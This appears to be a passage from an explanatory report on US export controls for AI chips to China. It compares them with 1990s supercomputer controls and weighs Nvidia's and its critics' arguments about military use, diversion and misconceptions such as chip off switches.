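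The arrangement combined a slower machine, a legal condition and a guard. As far as these accounts show, the Cray had no function that could distinguish weather forecasting from missile research. The guard could enforce the condition because there was one computer in one building. The 879,000 AI chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 would fill about 110,000 eight-chip servers, far too many to guard in this way.

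A proposed sale of a Cray supercomputer to Israel showed that the approach had limits even then. Many university scientists would have used the Cray over a network, and the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* quotes a US official who thought that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access." The Department of Energy initially opposed the sale but came to prefer it to selling several smaller computers. It reasoned that scientists secretly working on a bomb would be harder to detect on small machines in their own buildings.

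### How ordinary computers caught up

Regulators used speed to decide which computers to control. They measured it in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. In 1991, a ceiling of 900 MTOPS forced Cray to abandon a sale to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, according to Business Standard.

These limits soon became outdated. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised the official definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. Two years later, officials regarded 3,000 to 5,000 MTOPS as mid-range. By 2002, companies could sell computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, almost a thousand times the old 195 MTOPS threshold, to most civilian buyers in China and India without an individual license.

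One reason was that engineers had learned to combine many ordinary processors. In India, a government laboratory built a parallel computer called Flosolver. *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (Down To Earth, 1994) reports the project leader's claim that it matched the Cray's computing power at a fortieth of the price. That was the builder's own assessment, but ordinary hardware was becoming more powerful. By 1999, Apple was advertising its Power Mac G4 desktop as so fast that the US government classified it as a weapon.

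But some of the military concerns were justified. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) records that an IBM subsidiary paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million that year for illegally exporting computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress had already required advance clearance and checks after delivery for faster computers going to about 50 countries.

In the 1990s, the processors in supercomputers were becoming more like those in desktop computers. It was reasonable then to conclude from this history that computers differ mainly in speed, that many slow ones can replace a fast one, and that controls only delay access to computing power. AI chips have since become less like desktop processors. People today may have got the belief from this history, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

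### Where the picture is wrong

An AI chip can run almost any program, but its speed advantage is mostly in matrix multiplication. It would run a browser worse than a laptop's processor does, and even hundreds of laptops would be a poor replacement for it.

AI chips also differ in ways that a single number can't capture. The H20 has a far lower total processing performance (TPP) than the H100, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it about 20 percent ahead at running models. That lead applies only when memory speed is the limit.

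Critics of chip sales sometimes overlook these differences too. In a letter about the H200 that the Senate Banking Committee published, senators called the H20 "the most powerful AI chip that the United States has ever sold" to China. The H20 has faster memory than the H800, which Nvidia sold there in 2023, but the H800 is much better for training.

Computing power is not interchangeable, partly because changing chips also means changing software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* says that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Huawei chips. An opponent of the controls, a letter writer quoted by Tom's Hardware, argues that much of Nvidia's value is in its software and integrated design.

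An H100-class chip costs roughly $30,000 to $40,000, including a share of the server, while a typical chip in a car or washing machine costs a few dollars or less. Droulers reports in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* that Nvidia's flagship products are systems with up to 72 GPUs that cost millions of dollars. AI chips also do not always lose value quickly. TechSpot reports that B200s were renting or trading at prices equivalent to 158 percent of their original cost.

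Export controls cover a tiny share of all chips. When the first controls arrived in 2022, Nvidia said that the A100, the H100 and systems containing them were its only current products affected, according to Gamers Nexus. The list has since grown to include the fastest gaming cards. The semiconductor industry sells about a trillion chips a year, from simple sensors to processors, so even if 20 million of them fell under 3A090, that would be one in 50,000. Their share of the industry's revenue is far larger because each one costs so much.

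Nvidia had over 80 percent of the AI chip market in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. A government can control a product with so few makers much more easily than one that hundreds of factories produce.

The lesson of the 1990s still partly holds, because BIS will eventually control fairly ordinary graphics cards if it never raises its TPP threshold.

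### Where the picture is right

The same AI chip can run a hospital's scan software or a military program, and it cannot detect which one it is running.

China's armed forces have sought the same chips that companies buy. The data company WireScreen examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that more than 540 of them name specific AI chips or similar accelerators by model. (The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.)

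A procurement record does not prove that anyone delivered the chips. The Wire China reports that a company called Sitonholy won a contract worth about $117,000 in 2022 to supply accelerators to a military unit in Guangdong, but the records don't show whether it fulfilled the contract. The US government sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support China's military modernization.

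These records make it hard to accept Huang's argument that China's military will avoid American chips. Butts's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang brushes off US fears* reports that he said in 2025 that the military "simply can't rely on" them because the United States could restrict them at any time. That risk is real, but it evidently didn't stop military buyers from trying to buy the chips.

Nvidia has since argued that the numbers are too small to matter. A spokesperson told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the Chinese military relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs." Nvidia also said, according to Tom's Hardware, that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips. That may be true of the largest training runs, but DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000, and a military laboratory may need only a few dozen.

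### Jetliners, pickup trucks and atomic bombs

Nvidia has claimed that commercial chip sales are no more of a security threat than "uncontrolled products like commercial jetliners and consumer pickup trucks," according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The comparison has some force, because most AI chips, like most trucks, are never used for military work. Armies use many civilian products, and banning all of them would end most trade.

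But these products have military uses too. Armed groups around the world mount guns on pickup trucks, and the US Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft is based on the Boeing 737. Jetliners are on the Commerce Control List, and sellers need a license to send them to countries such as Iran and Russia.

A ban on selling trucks would also achieve less than a ban on selling AI chips. Companies in many countries, including China, make pickups, so an American ban would hardly affect China's army. China has fewer alternatives to Nvidia's best chips. A model trained on one group of chips can also be copied to thousands of other machines, whereas a truck can carry only one load at a time.

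The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the United States would not sell China F-35 fighters and shouldn't sell it chips that threaten American forces. This comparison treats chips too much like weapons. An F-35 has no civilian use, but a business could use H200s for an ordinary purpose such as recommending videos.

The group also conflates AI chips with other technology in some of its evidence. It cites a US company that paid $140 million after its "chip software" supported Chinese hypersonic missile simulations, but that software was for designing chips. The group also mentions American chips in Russian military equipment, but most of those are cheap, ordinary components that 3A090 does not cover. Both examples show that export controls can fail, but they provide little evidence of what an H200 would add to China's military.

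Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compared selling China advanced AI chips to selling North Korea nuclear weapons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such comparisons "stupid," according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He pointed out that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he recommends them to his family.

Huang is right that a GPU is not a weapon, but his reply assumes that all GPUs are alike. Most of the billion people he mentions own graphics cards for games and design work, which usually fall outside 3A090, so the safety of those cards is weak evidence that a data center with 50,000 H100s is safe. Amodei's comparison has the opposite weakness, because a nuclear weapon, unlike a chip, has no use in a hospital or a shop.

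When Huang appeared before the Senate in December 2026, he called export compliance "essential to protecting national security" in his written statement and conceded that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that chip sales are no more of a threat than sales of pickup trucks.

### Misconceptions in the other direction

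People can also overestimate how much control the United States has. The table lists common misconceptions of both kinds.

| Misconception | What is true |
| --- | --- |
| Any chip can replace any other | Chips differ in speed, memory, links and software |
| The controls cover most chips | They cover a tiny share of chips, though a large share of the industry's revenue |
| A higher TPP always means a more useful chip | The H20 can generate text faster than the H100 for some users |
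| Exported AI chips contain an off switch | No public evidence shows one, though nobody has ruled it out |
| A location check can shut a chip down | The check reports where the chip is, and the chip keeps working |
| The United States bans all chips for China | Most chips need no license, and BIS has approved licenses for some fast ones |
| US control ends at the border | A resale, reexport or change of use abroad can require a license |
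| A BIS license limits what the chip can compute | The license binds people and companies, and the chip runs as before |

The misconception that existing chips have off switches is understandable. News reports on China's summons of Nvidia mentioned concerns that someone could turn off H20 chips remotely (e.g., Fortune, 2025). Some experts feared that even location checks could eventually lead to more intrusive controls (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A reader could easily mistake this concern about future chips for a description of existing ones.

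"Banned" is also misleading for many chips. President Trump approved sales of the H200 in December 2025, but not of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Fortune (2025). US law may also not be the only reason a chip is not on sale in China. Space War attributed an earlier absence of Nvidia chips there partly to Chinese government bans.

US export controls still legally apply to chips after they leave the country, though US authorities often struggle to enforce the rules abroad. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a smuggling network that handled H100s and H200s (The National, 2025). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that by late November 2026, investigators were looking into whether other chips had been unlawfully rerouted, and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies.

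The rules can affect customers in American shops. TechSpot reports that in 2026 the retailer Micro Center began asking buyers of computers with an RTX 5090 to sign a form promising not to take the machines out of the country.
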